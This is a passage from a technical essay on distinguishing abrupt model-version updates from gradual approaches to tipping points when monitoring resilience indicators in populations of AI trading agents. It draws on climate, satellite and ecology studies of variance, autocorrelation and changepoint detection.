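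The probe also has to go to the same service and model as the agents' requests. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so a probe sent to OpenAI would miss a change in Azure's filters. If a deployer moves its agents to another model and the analyst keeps probing the old one, the probe's answers will stay the same even though every agent now runs on a different model.

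Finally, a probe contains none of the agents' prompts, memories or tools. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in its managed agents to addresses that had already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. On October 30, OpenAI changed how its agents compress long histories by default. A trading agent that relies on news or on its own notes could behave differently after either change, even if its model's answers to "x" stayed the same. The probe misses these outside causes, so the analyst has to rule them out using release notes and the deployer's records before concluding that the market itself has changed.

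Changes caused by agents' memories are harder to classify. If agents grow cautious because their notes are full of recent losses, the market's own history has changed their behaviour, and a steady probe correctly indicates a cause inside the system. But the probe will also stay steady if a deployer deletes those notes, even though that cause is outside the system.

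## Reading the indicators for signs of a step or a gradual approach

With a list of dated version changes, the analyst can test whether a rise in the indicators fits one of those changes. The checks below start with those that take the least effort and again use the simulated market as the main example.

### Where the rise begins

To check whether an update alone explains a rise in the indicators, the analyst can discard all data from after the update, detrend the rest and repeat the trend test. The update cannot have affected windows that end before it, so if the indicators were already rising, it cannot be the whole explanation. The analyst has to discard the later data before detrending, because if the update caused a jump, a smooth curve fitted across it would distort the detrended values just before the jump.

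Finding no rise before the update is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose φ drifts from 0.70 to 0.85 over 1,000 rounds, with an update halfway. Before the update, φ averages 0.72 over the first 250 rounds and 0.76 over the next 250. The standard error of that 0.04 difference is about 0.06, so the analyst would usually miss the drift.

The indicators level off one window length after an abrupt step. If they keep climbing beyond that point, a single abrupt step cannot explain the continued rise, but a staged rollout could. So could agents slowly losing habits they inherited from the old model, or a real approach to a tipping point.

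Near a fold, φ also climbs faster and faster. If the control parameter moves at a constant rate and φ starts at 0.70, φ reaches 0.73 a quarter of the way to the fold, 0.78 halfway and 0.84 at three quarters. A step in recovery instead produces a nearly straight ramp. To see the difference, the analyst needs a full window length without another update, which is impossible with quarterly updates and a one-year window.

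### Halving the window

A step and a drift can look the same in one window and different in another. In the first row of the table, all traders switch from Gemini to Sonnet at once, which raises φ from 0.70 to 0.77. In the second row, φ drifts from 0.70 to 0.85 over 1,000 rounds.

| Cause | Rise per 100 rounds, 500-round window | Rise per 100 rounds, 250-round window | Length of rise, 500-round window | Length of rise, 250-round window |
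|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight switch | 0.014 | 0.028 | 500 rounds | 250 rounds |
| Steady drift | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1,500 rounds | 1,250 rounds |

With the longer window, the two slopes are almost equal. Halving the window makes the ramp from the switch half as long and twice as steep but does not change the slope of the drift. It also makes the hump from a jump in level half as wide but does not change its height.

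The two lengths also show how long the underlying change took. A change that lasts D rounds affects a window of W rounds for D + W rounds, so

D = 2 × (length of rise with half the window) − (length of rise with the full window)

If the indicators rise for 160 days with a 100-day window and for 110 days with a 50-day window, the rise lasts 60 days longer than the window in both cases, so D is 60 days. An overnight update could not have caused that rise, but a two-month rollout could. The check measures how fast a change happened but not what caused it, since an exchange can also change its trading rules overnight.

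A step can easily produce a trend that stays positive over a range of windows, which analysts often treat as evidence that a result is robust. If traders switch models after observation 750 of 1,000, Kendall's τ for the autocorrelation is 0.75 with a window of 500 and 0.56 with a window of 250, ignoring sampling noise. To tell a step from a gradual approach, the analyst has to compare the slopes or lengths of the rises across windows.

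Sampling noise limits this check. With 250 rounds on each side of the switch, the standard error of the change in φ is 0.06, nearly as large as the change of 0.07. Each side would need about 1,700 rounds for the change to reach three standard errors. A large jump in level is much easier to recognise.

Sliding windows also weaken real signals. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of a system that moved quickly through a fold. Variability rose much less when measured in sliding windows than when measured across all runs at each moment, and detrending inside each window reduced the rise further. An analyst who halves the window should therefore detrend the whole record once and use the same detrended data for both window lengths.

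### Which measures move together

The table shows the values an analyst would measure in a rolling window if only one thing changed. The last column is the innovation variance estimated from the other two measures as Var(x)(1 − φ²).

| Change | Mean | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Estimated innovation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in level | Moves to a new level | Rises, then falls back | Rises, then falls back | Rises, then falls back |
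| Step to larger noise | Unchanged | Rises, then levels off | Unchanged | Rises in proportion to the variance |
| Step to slower recovery | Unchanged | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Nearly unchanged |
| Measurement step that adds random error | Unchanged | Rises, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Rises by a larger percentage than the variance |
| Measurement step that stretches the scale | Usually changes | Rises, then levels off | Unchanged | Rises in proportion to the variance |
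| Gradual approach to a fold | Usually drifts | Rises faster and faster | Rises faster and faster | Unchanged |

The table is for data that the analyst has not detrended. For the stretched scale, it leaves out the brief hump that a shift in the mean would add.

For example, if a series has φ = 0.7 and a variance of 1, a new scoring model that adds independent errors with a variance of 0.5 raises the recorded variance to 1.5 and lowers the recorded autocorrelation to 0.7/1.5 = 0.47. The rise in variance looks like a loss of resilience and the fall in autocorrelation looks like a gain, although the system has not changed.

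Indicators that move in opposite directions are therefore a reason to check the measurement first. An analyst who has kept the old messages can rescore them with the new scoring model to see directly how the two versions differ. Rescoring also identifies a stretched scale, which affects every measure except the mean in the same way as larger noise.

The indicators often disagree in practice. Lohmann cites studies of a simulated collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in which variance and autocorrelation often changed very differently, and so doubts that the signals came from slowing down. One of the studies searched for places and variables where variability rose and found about as many where it fell. An analyst who watches hundreds of measures of an agent population will likewise find some that rise.

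### Estimating the innovation variance

If slowing down is the only change, the variance grows because disturbances last longer, and the estimated variance of the disturbances themselves, variance × (1 − φ²), stays constant. For example, when φ rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the variance from 1.96 to 3.60, the estimates are 1.96 × 0.51 and 3.60 × 0.2775, which both equal 1.00. If the estimate changes, something other than the speed of recovery has changed.

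This estimate is more precise than the estimate of the variance itself. With 500 observations, its standard error is about 6 percent, compared with 11 percent for the variance at φ = 0.70 and 16 percent at φ = 0.85.

It can also expose a loss of resilience that an update has hidden. In the earlier example of quieter agents, the price's variance ends at its starting value, but the estimated innovation variance falls from 1.00 to 0.54, a sign that smaller disturbances have offset slower recovery.

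In the simulated market, estimating both φ and s² can help to distinguish a change in the agents from a change in the market. There, φ = 1 − d·g, where d is the price impact and g is the agents' gap sensitivity, and s² is d² times the variance of the average remainder. For Sonnet traders starting at d = 0.20, φ rises from 0.77 to 0.83 if either g or d falls by a quarter. However, s² stays the same if g falls and drops by 44 percent if d falls. This method works only if the remainders stay the same, and a new model version may well change them.

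A jump in level inside the window distorts the estimate. With the earlier 2-dollar jump and φ = 0.3, the estimate rises from 0.91 to 1.16 while the jump is in the middle of the window. A jump can multiply the estimate by at most 2/(1 + φ), an increase of only 18 percent at φ = 0.7, so in a slow market even a large jump can be mistaken for slowing down on this measure.

The estimate also adds no new data, because it is calculated from the variance and the autocorrelation. Those two numbers cannot determine three unknowns (φ, s² and the variance of the measurement error). In the scoring example, the recorded variance of 1.5 and autocorrelation of 0.47 would also fit a market without measurement error in which φ = 0.47 and s² = 1.17. The autocorrelation between observations two steps apart can help distinguish the two cases. It would be 0.47² = 0.22 without measurement error, but it is 0.49/1.5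 = 0.33 with the scoring error. With 500 observations, that gap is about three standard errors.

### Comparing systems that share only a provider

If an update caused the rise, it should appear around the same date in otherwise unconnected systems that use the same model. If it also appears in systems that use other providers' models, a common outside cause, such as a turbulent week of news, is more likely. If it appears in only one system, the cause is probably local, such as a deployer's new prompt or a change in market depth.

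Comparing markets also helps with sampling noise, because the change in φ can be averaged across them. With 500 rounds before and after the switch from Gemini to Sonnet, the standard error of the change is about 0.04 in one market. For the average over ten unconnected markets, it is 0.014, so the rise of 0.07 is clearly distinguishable from noise.

The comparison should use autocorrelation rather than variance, because the same update can raise variance in a deep market and lower it in a thin one. The update lowers g by 0.36, which raises the autocorrelation φ by d × 0.36 in both markets. An analyst who knows each market's depth can check whether φ rose more where d is larger, as it should have if the update caused the rise.

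Unconnected systems may be hard to find, because two markets with different assets can still share traders, news feeds or copied agent designs. The analyst also has to check that the other providers did not change their models in the same week.

The indicator minus the average of the comparison systems should not be treated as the true resilience. If an update slows recovery in every market that uses the model, the subtraction removes a real loss of resilience. *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (Smith, Zotta and colleagues, 2023), which deals with satellite records, warns against subtracting a global average for the same reason.

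### A record merged from five satellite sensors

Smith and colleagues faced a problem with satellite data similar to the one that arises when a record spans several model versions. Ecologists had used long satellite records to judge whether forests were losing resilience. One of these records, covering 1987 to 2017, estimates the water content of vegetation from five sensors that differed in reliability and operated over different, overlapping periods. Its compilers had matched the sensors' readings to one another, but such matching usually aims to preserve means and trends and may not preserve variance and autocorrelation.

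To find out how much this mattered, Smith and colleagues simulated vegetation whose recovery and disturbances never changed. They added measurement noise for each sensor according to its reliability, averaged the sensors available on each day, and took two-week means. They generated 1,000 such series at a time and computed variance and autocorrelation in five-year windows. Any change in these indicators, apart from chance, had to come from the changing mix of sensors.

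In the simulated vegetation itself, the two indicators rose and fell together almost perfectly. The changing sensor noise pushed them in opposite directions, as in the worked example above. They still mostly moved together in individual series when the noise was weak, but moved apart when it was strong.

The result changed when Smith and colleagues took the median of each indicator across all 1,000 series. The medians moved in opposite directions even when the noise was weak. Chance fluctuations differ between series and largely cancel out, but the sensors change on the same dates in every series, so the effect of those changes remains. Combining the series before computing the indicators weakened the bias.

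The real record showed a similar contrast. Its global median indicators followed the simulated ones quite closely, which suggests that part of the apparent worldwide change in resilience came from the satellites. But in most individual places, the two indicators moved together. Smith and colleagues consider those local results more reliable.

A dashboard that averages an indicator over many groups of agents could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one language model scores the messages of 100 separate groups. Without scoring errors, each group's scores would have a variance of 1 and φ = 0.70, but the model adds errors with a variance of 0.05, which lowers the recorded autocorrelation to 0.67. Replacing it with a model that doesn't make these errors raises the autocorrelation to 0.70. With 500 observations before and after the change, this rise is less than one standard error in a single group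 but about seven standard errors in the average over all 100. The dashboard would appear to show a precisely measured loss of resilience everywhere on the same day, and the main clue to the mistake would be a 5 percent fall in the average variance.

Combining the raw series before computing the indicators helps only if the series describe the same thing, such as ten samples of messages from one market. Averaging the prices of separate markets can hide the one approaching a tipping point, as in the example based on Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen. For separate groups, a dashboard is better if it shows each group's indicators and counts the groups in which both are rising.

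### The Amazon without merged data

One of the disputed findings came from an earlier study, which used the merged record to report that the Amazon rainforest had been losing resilience since the early 2000s. Blaschke, Nian and colleagues (2023) re-examined this finding in *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest*. Instead of merging records, they looked for trends separately in one sensor's data from 2002 to 2011 and its successor's data from 2012 to 2020.

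They added a third indicator, the average correlation between a place and its neighbours within 100 kilometres, which should rise when connected places recover more slowly. They counted the grid cells in which all three indicators rose. If each indicator had an independent 50 percent chance of rising, all three would rise in 12.5 percent of cells.

| Sensor and frequency band | Period | Cells in which all three indicators rose |
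|---|---|---|
| First sensor, C-band | 2002–2011 | 29.5% |
| First sensor, X-band | 2002–2011 | 59.3% |
| Second sensor, C1-band | 2012–2020 | 24.5% |
| Second sensor, C2-band | 2012–2020 | 21.5% |

Blaschke and colleagues conclude that their results partly confirm the earlier finding, with clearer signs before 2012 than after. They also computed the indicators for rainfall and found that changes in rainfall statistics did not explain the vegetation pattern.

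The 12.5 percent benchmark is too low because the indicators tend to rise together even by chance. In an AR(1) series with φ = 0.7, the sampling errors of variance and autocorrelation have a correlation of about 0.81, so both rise by chance about 40 percent of the time, not the 25 percent expected if they were independent. For three positively related indicators, the benchmark should be between 12.5 and 50 percent. Only the X-band result is clearly above that range, and even there neighbouring cells are not independent evidence because they share the same weather.

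For a system of agents, the equivalent method is to look for trends within each segment. This prevents a version change from creating a trend, but segments can be short. The first sensor's record had 111 months, too few for two separate 60-month windows. Comparing only within segments also misses any loss that happens when the version changes.

### When both indicators rise without a gradual approach

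The rule that both indicators must rise cannot distinguish a step to slower recovery from a gradual approach to a tipping point. It also fails when disturbances become more correlated between rounds, for example because a new version repeats the same mistake for several rounds.

Boettner and Boers tested this with a simulated system that had no tipping point and a constant φ. During each run, they raised a, the correlation between successive disturbances, from 0 to 0.6. Variance and autocorrelation gave false alarms in nearly 100 percent of runs. Longer records made the problem worse because the change in the noise stood out more.

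The innovation variance does not help detect this false alarm either. In the earlier example, φ stayed at 0.70, but an a of 0.37 made it appear to be 0.85. If the fresh part of each disturbance keeps the same variance, the variance of the series rises from 1.96 to 3.86, while the estimated innovation variance rises by only 7 percent, about one standard error with 500 observations. In real slowing to φ = 0.85, the variance of the series would reach 3.60, so the two cases are almost identical on every measure in the table of signatures.

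The estimator that Boettner and Boers propose works as follows:

1. Measure the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series. Call it A.
2. Subtract A times the previous observation from each observation, and measure the lag-1 autocorrelation of what remains. Call it B.
3. In a long record, φ + a equals A + B, and φ × a equals B/A. The two unknowns are therefore the two solutions of z² − (A + B)z + B/A = 0.

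In the example, A is 0.85 and B is 0.22. The two values to be found therefore have a sum of 1.07 and a product of 0.26, which makes them 0.70 and 0.37. The formula does not determine which of them is φ. Choosing the larger one assumes that the market recovers more slowly than the agents' errors fade.

The method needs a lot of data. The equation has a real solution only if (A + B)² − 4B/A is not negative. In theory this quantity equals (φ − a)², so when φ and a are close, a small sampling error can push it below zero. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, found that the estimator worked well only on series much longer than the 700-observation windows they used, and left it out of their comparison.

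Their new methods fit a model of correlated noise either to the autocorrelations at the first three lags or to the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. They drew 5,000 random combinations of changing noise and simulated each with both weakening and constant recovery. Variance and autocorrelation distinguished the two cases least well, and longer records barely improved them. The new methods separated the cases almost perfectly with data up to the tipping point. With only the first 60 percent of the approach, they did less well but still clearly better than the others.

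Morr and Boers also face the problem that swapping φ and a leaves the statistics of the series unchanged. They could check the noise separately in one application, a climate model's simulation of the western Sahara drying about 6,000 years ago. The variance and autocorrelation of the vegetation both rose before the drying. Using their methods, Morr and Boers attributed this rise to weaker recovery. They assumed that rainfall was the source of the disturbances, and the correlation in the separate rainfall record showed no clear trend.

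Order logs could serve the same purpose in a market of agents. An analyst who has them can measure *a* directly by subtracting the part of each order that responds to the gap and averaging what remains across agents. A deployer sees only its own agents' orders, so its estimate may not represent the whole market.

Finally, one part of a system can influence another more strongly than the other influences it. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, showed that such asymmetry can produce the usual warning signs far from any tipping point. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, analysed a simple two-variable case. Applied to agents, one group's positions affect a second group's with strength κ, and the second group's positions affect the first's with strength 1/κ. The system's two recovery rates depend on the product of these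 strengths, which is always 1, so raising κ does not slow recovery, but it does increase the effect that every disturbance to the first group has on the second.

When κ rises from 1 to 3, the variance of the second group's positions grows from 0.60 to 1.67. Chekroun and Lucarini's formulas imply that, at the sampling interval they used, the autocorrelation rises from 0.984 to 0.994 and the estimated innovation variance rises by only 3 percent. An analyst who recorded only the second group would see all the signs of slowing down, even though recovery is as fast as before.

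Recording both groups solves most of this problem. Chekroun and Lucarini raised κ from 1 to 100 in one simulation without changing the recovery rates. In another, they kept κ at 1 and lowered the slower of the two recovery rates from 0.5 to 0.01. Variance grew about 980-fold in the first simulation and 8.7-fold in the second, so the first system looked much closer to tipping even though its recovery had not changed. They then regressed each variable on the previous values of both. The estimated recovery rate stayed near 0.48 in the first simulation and fell from 0.50 to 0.05 in the second.

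Each of their windows contained 100,000 observations, far more than most agent systems would produce between two updates. A real update would also rarely leave the product of the two influences exactly unchanged, so recovery would usually change somewhat along with asymmetry.

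## Estimating steps and gradual drift together

The checks so far compare indicators between windows or segments. An analyst can instead fit one model to the whole record and estimate the effect of each update and the gradual drift at the same time. Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, provide a starting point, an AR(1) model in which φ changes steadily:

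φ(t) = a + b·t

Time t runs from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end, so a is the initial φ and b is the total drift. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues wrote the model for Greenland ice cores. For a system of agents, the analyst adds a step at each known version change. With one update, the model is

φ(t) = a + b·t + c·u(t)

where u(t) is 0 before the update and 1 afterwards. If φ goes from 0.70 to 0.85 over the record and the update accounts for 0.07 of that, then c = 0.07 and b = 0.08. An analyst looking for an approaching tipping point wants to know b.

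Ordinary regression is enough to fit this model:

1. Subtract each segment's own mean from its observations, so that the level can differ between versions.
2. Regress each deviation on the previous deviation, on the previous deviation times t, and on the previous deviation times u(t), leaving out the pair of observations that straddles the update. The three coefficients are a, b and c.
3. Estimate the innovation variance s² in each segment from the residuals, then repeat the regression with each segment weighted by 1/s².

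The fit uses all the data at once, without a rolling window. The error rates and sample sizes below are derived from the AR(1) model, not from experiments with agents, unless a named study reports them.

### Why the noise needs its own steps

A jump in level raises the measured autocorrelation, so the level has to be free to step. The strength of the noise has to be free to step too, as an ice-core study illustrates. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues fitted their model to 17 stretches of the record, each ending in an abrupt warming, and found a significant rise in φ before several of the warmings. Their model assumes constant random forcing and lets the recovery rate determine both variance and autocorrelation. If the variance grows because the forcing gets stronger, the model can fit this only by raising φ.

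One of the three later helped to test that assumption. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) refitted the model with a standard deviation that could change independently of φ. The original version had flagged five events, each with a probability above 95 percent that φ had risen. In the refitted model, none of the five stayed above that threshold. In the clearest case, the probability fell from 99 to 20 percent, while the probability that the standard deviation had risen was above 99 percent. Another event fell only from 96 to 90 percent, so some evidence of a rise in φ remained. The refitted model also flagged one new event, in a stretch of only 70 observations, but 17 tests at this threshold would be expected to produce about one false alarm.

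A model update that makes the agents' errors larger or more alike could cause the same error in a statistical model that assumes constant noise. Allowing the level μ and the noise variance s² to jump at the update makes the estimate of φ only slightly less precise, because in a long AR(1) record the estimates of μ and s² are almost independent of the estimate of φ.

In an AR(1) series, as with independent observations, subtracting each segment's mean biases the estimate of φ downwards, here by about (1 + 3φ) divided by the segment's length. At φ = 0.70, this is 0.006 with 500 observations and 0.031 with 100. If a provider releases updates increasingly often, the segments get shorter and the growing bias can hide part of a real rise in φ.

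### What the steps in recovery cost

Letting φ itself step is far more expensive. In a record of n observations without steps, the standard error of the total drift is

SE(b) = √(12(1 − φ²)/n)

The 12 appears because times spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. With 5,000 observations and φ near 0.7, the standard error is 0.035.

Now suppose that updates divide the record into K equal segments and φ can step at each one. The steps absorb every difference between segments, so only the slope inside each segment gives information about b. A segment covers 1/K of the time, and the variance of the times inside it is 1/K² as large. The standard error therefore grows K-fold:

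SE(b) = K × √(12(1 − φ²)/n)

The last column of the table gives the total drift that a test at the 5 percent level would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Segments in 5,000 observations | Standard error of total drift | Drift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.140 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.98 |

In a record without updates, a drift from 0.70 to 0.85 is more than four standard errors, and a test would almost always detect it. With ten segments, the same drift is less than half a standard error, and the test would detect it about 7 percent of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm.

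Nine free steps can fit a steady rise almost perfectly, as a staircase approximates a ramp. Comparing the first and last segments still gives the total change, but not how much of it came from the updates.

A single step is also hard to measure. To detect a change from φ₁ to φ₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, an analyst needs this many observations on each side of the update:

n = 7.85 × ((1 − φ₁²) + (1 − φ₂²)) / (φ₂ − φ₁)²

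For the switch from Gemini to Sonnet at d = 0.2, φ rises from 0.698 to 0.770, and n is about 1,400. With one price per trading day, that is more than five years of prices both before and after the update.

Recording the price more often would not help much. Even if the price moved continuously and an analyst recorded it continuously, the standard error of the recovery rate would be only 17 percent lower than with one observation per round. Precision depends mainly on how many times the system has had the chance to recover, which more frequent readings do not increase.

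Drift is hard to detect even without steps. Sørbye and colleagues simulated series whose persistence changed steadily by a random amount, often a small one. Their model detected 29 percent of the increases with 200 observations and 67 percent with 1,000. Kendall's τ on rolling windows detected 18 and 43 percent, respectively. Both methods gave false alarms in less than 2 percent of the series without an increase. In a real ocean-circulation record, *WAIVES* (2026) estimated that the recovery rate was changing by −1.1 per year per century, with an uncertainty of 1.2, so the trend could not be distinguished from zero.

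An analyst who records several variables has more parameters to estimate. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin, 2026) estimates recovery from a matrix that relates each variable to the previous values of all of them, and shows how to calculate standard errors for the resulting recovery rates. With two variables, the matrix has four entries, and a new model version could change all four.

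### Measuring each version outside the market

Estimating the steps from the same record as the drift makes the drift estimate less precise. Measuring the agents separately avoids this. In the simulated market, φ = 1 − d·g, so an analyst who knows the price impact d can predict the step from the gap sensitivity g of the old and new versions, as measured by Ross and colleagues.

To measure g, the analyst gives each version the same set of trading scenarios with different gaps between price and value, and regresses the orders on the gaps. Suppose the orders scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 dollars. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of g is 10/(10 × √100) = 0.1. At d = 0.2, this gives a standard error of 0.02 in the predicted φ. Estimating φ that precisely from a market record would take about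 1,300 rounds.

If the predicted φ of each version has an independent error with standard deviation τ, the standard error of the drift becomes approximately

SE(b) = √(12(1 − φ²)/n + 12τ²/K)

For 5,000 observations, ten versions and τ = 0.02, this is 0.041. The analyst recovers nearly all the precision lost to the free steps, because comparisons between segments again provide evidence about b.

The formula also applies if an analyst hasn't measured g but assumes that versions differ at random, without a trend. If the versions' effects on φ have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.065. However, if each release makes the agents a little less responsive than the last, the analyst will count the whole series of updates as gradual drift. Measuring g is safer because it would reveal such a trend.

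The prediction is only as good as the estimate of d. If d is 20 percent too low, every predicted step is 20 percent too small. Such errors partly cancel if some updates raise φ and others lower it, but they add up if all the updates go in the same direction. When d itself may be drifting, the analyst can fit

φ(t) = 1 − (d₀ + d₁·t) × g(t)

where g(t) is the measured gap sensitivity of the version running at time t. This model has two unknowns, d₀ and d₁, however many updates there are. A negative d₁ would mean that the market is deepening and the agents' corrections are losing force.

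Agents may also behave differently in the market than in the scenarios. They may carry over habits from an older version's notes, or respond to other agents, as the single Gemini agent did when it began to follow the trend among Qwen agents. The analyst should compare each predicted step with the step in the record. If the two differ by much more than their combined standard error, the prediction leaves out something that affects the agents' behavior.

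That comparison needs data too. In the earlier example, the switch to Sonnet explained 0.07 of a rise from 0.70 to 0.85. With 500 rounds on each side of the switch and a perfect prediction, the unexplained 0.08 would be about two standard errors from zero. With an error of 0.1 in each measured g, it would be about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Replaying recorded conditions

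The analyst can compare versions more efficiently by giving both the same recorded market conditions. Much of what makes an order unusual, such as a sharp recent trend, affects both versions alike and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one version's order from the other's. If the two versions' remainders each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ² instead of 2σ².

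Ross and colleagues found an average correlation of ρ = 0.48 between different models. At that correlation, a replay needs about half as many answers as a comparison on separate conditions. If successive versions from one provider were correlated at 0.8, it would need a fifth as many. The 0.48 applies to averages of five answers per scenario, so single answers would probably be less correlated and the reduction smaller.

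A replay measures how the two versions' orders differ, but the recorded price does not react to the new version's orders. So to find φ, the analyst still has to combine the new g with d, or run both versions in a simulated market where their orders move the price. The analyst has to run the replay before the old version shuts down.

### Timing the recovery from known disturbances

The analyst can also measure φ directly by pushing the system away from its usual state by a known amount and recording how quickly it returns. If s² = 1 and φ = 0.70, the price normally varies by about 1.40 dollars around the value. After a push of 4.20 dollars, 2.94 dollars remain on average one round later. The remainder would be 3.23 dollars if φ were 0.77.

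A push of size A gives as much information about φ as A²/s² ordinary observations, so the 4.20-dollar push gives as much as about 18 rounds of passive observation. If the analyst made one such push every ten rounds, they could detect the switch from Gemini to Sonnet using about 510 rounds on each side instead of 1,400.

Known pushes also help separate slow recovery from long-lasting errors, which are hard to tell apart in passive data. The effect of a single push on the price fades at rate φ, no matter how correlated the agents' other errors are.

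The information from a push grows with the square of its size, so a small push reveals little. A push of 1.40 dollars provides only as much information as two observations. A large push is more informative, but it could carry a system with little resilience over the threshold. It may also take the system so far from its usual state that the agents no longer respond in proportion to the gap. Randomizing the direction and timing of pushes makes them harder for the agents to anticipate.

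This method suits a population that one organisation runs. In a public market, deliberately moving the price could break the rules against manipulation. An analyst could instead use accidental disturbances of known size, such as a mistaken order, though these may be rare.

### When the dates are unknown

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows from announcements or probes when the model changed. Without those dates, the analyst has to find the breaks in the record, and breaks are easily confused with persistence.

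*Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which persistence hides real breaks. The paper simulates an AR(1) series with φ = 0.7 and three shifts in its mean, then fits it with and without the shifts. The estimate of φ was 0.689 with the shifts. It rose to 0.751 without them, because the model could only fit the long stretches above and below the overall mean as slow recovery. This error is nearly as large as the real effect of switching from Gemini to Sonnet.

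The wrong model also scored slightly better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common measure for choosing between models:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model, and k is the number of estimated parameters. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 observations, each parameter adds a penalty of 6.9 to the score. If the date and the new level of each break both count as parameters, three breaks add 41. Raising φ from 0.689 to 0.751 adds no penalty, because both models already contain φ.

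The example was typical. When φ was 0.7, Grantham and colleagues' method, which minimises the BIC, typically found no breaks in series that had three. A competing method, Wild Contrast Maximization, kept finding the right number. When it compares two models, it estimates φ from the one with more breaks, so that an inflated estimate of φ cannot hide real breaks. But it also found more false breaks in series that had none.

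Knowing the dates of the breaks makes the comparison fairer. Three breaks then add 21 to the score instead of 41, and the analyst no longer has to search hundreds of possible positions, some of which will look like breaks by chance.

Persistence can also make a series appear to have breaks. When φ is high, a disturbance keeps the series above its mean for several observations, and a run of such disturbances resembles a shift in level. Grantham and colleagues cite an analysis of global temperature in which an apparent recent surge in warming was no longer significant once the model allowed for a φ of about 0.53. The surge would have had to be at least 55 percent larger to be detectable.

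For an AR(1) series with coefficient φ, the variance of the mean over a long stretch is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent observations. This factor is 5.7 at φ = 0.70 and 12.3 at φ = 0.85. Because φ rises as a system loses resilience, an analyst who ignores autocorrelation will find more and more false breaks, and might mistake a real approach to a tipping point for a series of unannounced updates.

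Allowing for autocorrelation removes this error but makes real jumps harder to detect. Subtracting φ times the previous observation from each observation leaves independent noise but shrinks a jump in level to 1 − φ times its original size. A 2-dollar jump becomes 0.60 dollars at φ = 0.70 and 0.30 dollars at φ = 0.85, so the analyst needs four times as many observations to detect it at φ = 0.85 as at φ = 0.70.

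The problem is worse if the series has long memory, meaning that its autocorrelation fades so slowly that even very distant observations remain noticeably related. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) proves that a BIC which treats such a series as independent noise will almost certainly find a break in a long enough record, even if there are none. The improvement in fit from a false break grows as n^(2d), while the penalty grows only as log n. Here d, between 0 and 0.5, measures the memory and is unrelated to the price impact. At d = 0.2, going from 1,000 to 10,000 observations multiplies the improvement by 2.5 and the penalty by only 1.3, so more data makes the error more likely.

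Because breaks in turn inflate estimates of memory, Nikseresht estimates breaks and memory together. The algorithm filters out the memory estimated so far, finds the best breaks in what remains, re-estimates the memory with those breaks in place, and repeats until the result stops changing. In 14 years of New England electricity demand, the method that ignored memory chose six breaks, the most it was allowed, while the joint method chose four. One of those four breaks falls in mid-September 2008, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

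The estimated memory left in the demand data was 0.25 with no breaks, 0.02 with the six breaks found by ignoring memory, and 0.12 with the four found by estimating both together. Leaving out breaks therefore gave about double the joint estimate of memory, while ignoring memory attributed nearly all the persistence to breaks. The joint result is also uncertain, because three breaks fitted almost as well as four.

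Long memory also delays live detection. Nikseresht calculated the delay for a detector that averages at least five years between false alarms. If the level shifts by one standard deviation of the daily disturbances, detection takes about 16 days without long memory, 67 days at d = 0.2 and 350 days at d = 0.3. If the shift is twice as large, the delays are 4, 8 and 14 days. A probe of the model could date the same update to within hours or days, regardless of the market's memory.

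### Comparing complete explanations

An estimate of b answers one question about the record. An analyst can also write down each possible explanation as a complete model and ask which one makes the data most likely. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, did this with two models. In the stable model, the system returns to a fixed level at a constant rate. In the deteriorating model, it approaches a fold, and the remaining distance r shrinks steadily:

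r(t) = r₀ − m·t

The recovery rate is proportional to √r. If m = 0, nothing deteriorates and the model reduces to the stable one.

They fitted both models to the data by maximum likelihood and calculated the deviance, which is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The deteriorating model always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter, so a positive deviance is not enough to show deterioration. To find out what values to expect, they simulated 500 series from each fitted model, refitted both models to every series, and compared the two sets of deviances. The more the two sets overlap, the harder it is to tell from the data which explanation is right.

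Boettiger and Hastings applied the method to a simulated population that collapses as its environment worsens, a laboratory population of water fleas pushed towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record that ends in a climate transition. The table shows how many of the simulated deteriorating series each method detected at a false alarm rate of 5 percent on the stable series.

| Data | Observations | Detected by trend in variance | Detected by deviance |
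|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

The trend in variance did no better than chance for the water fleas and the ice core. Comparing models did not always work better than using the variance, though. When the threshold was set to detect 90 percent of the deteriorating populations in the first row, the deviance gave false alarms for 55 percent of the stable populations and the variance for 49 percent.

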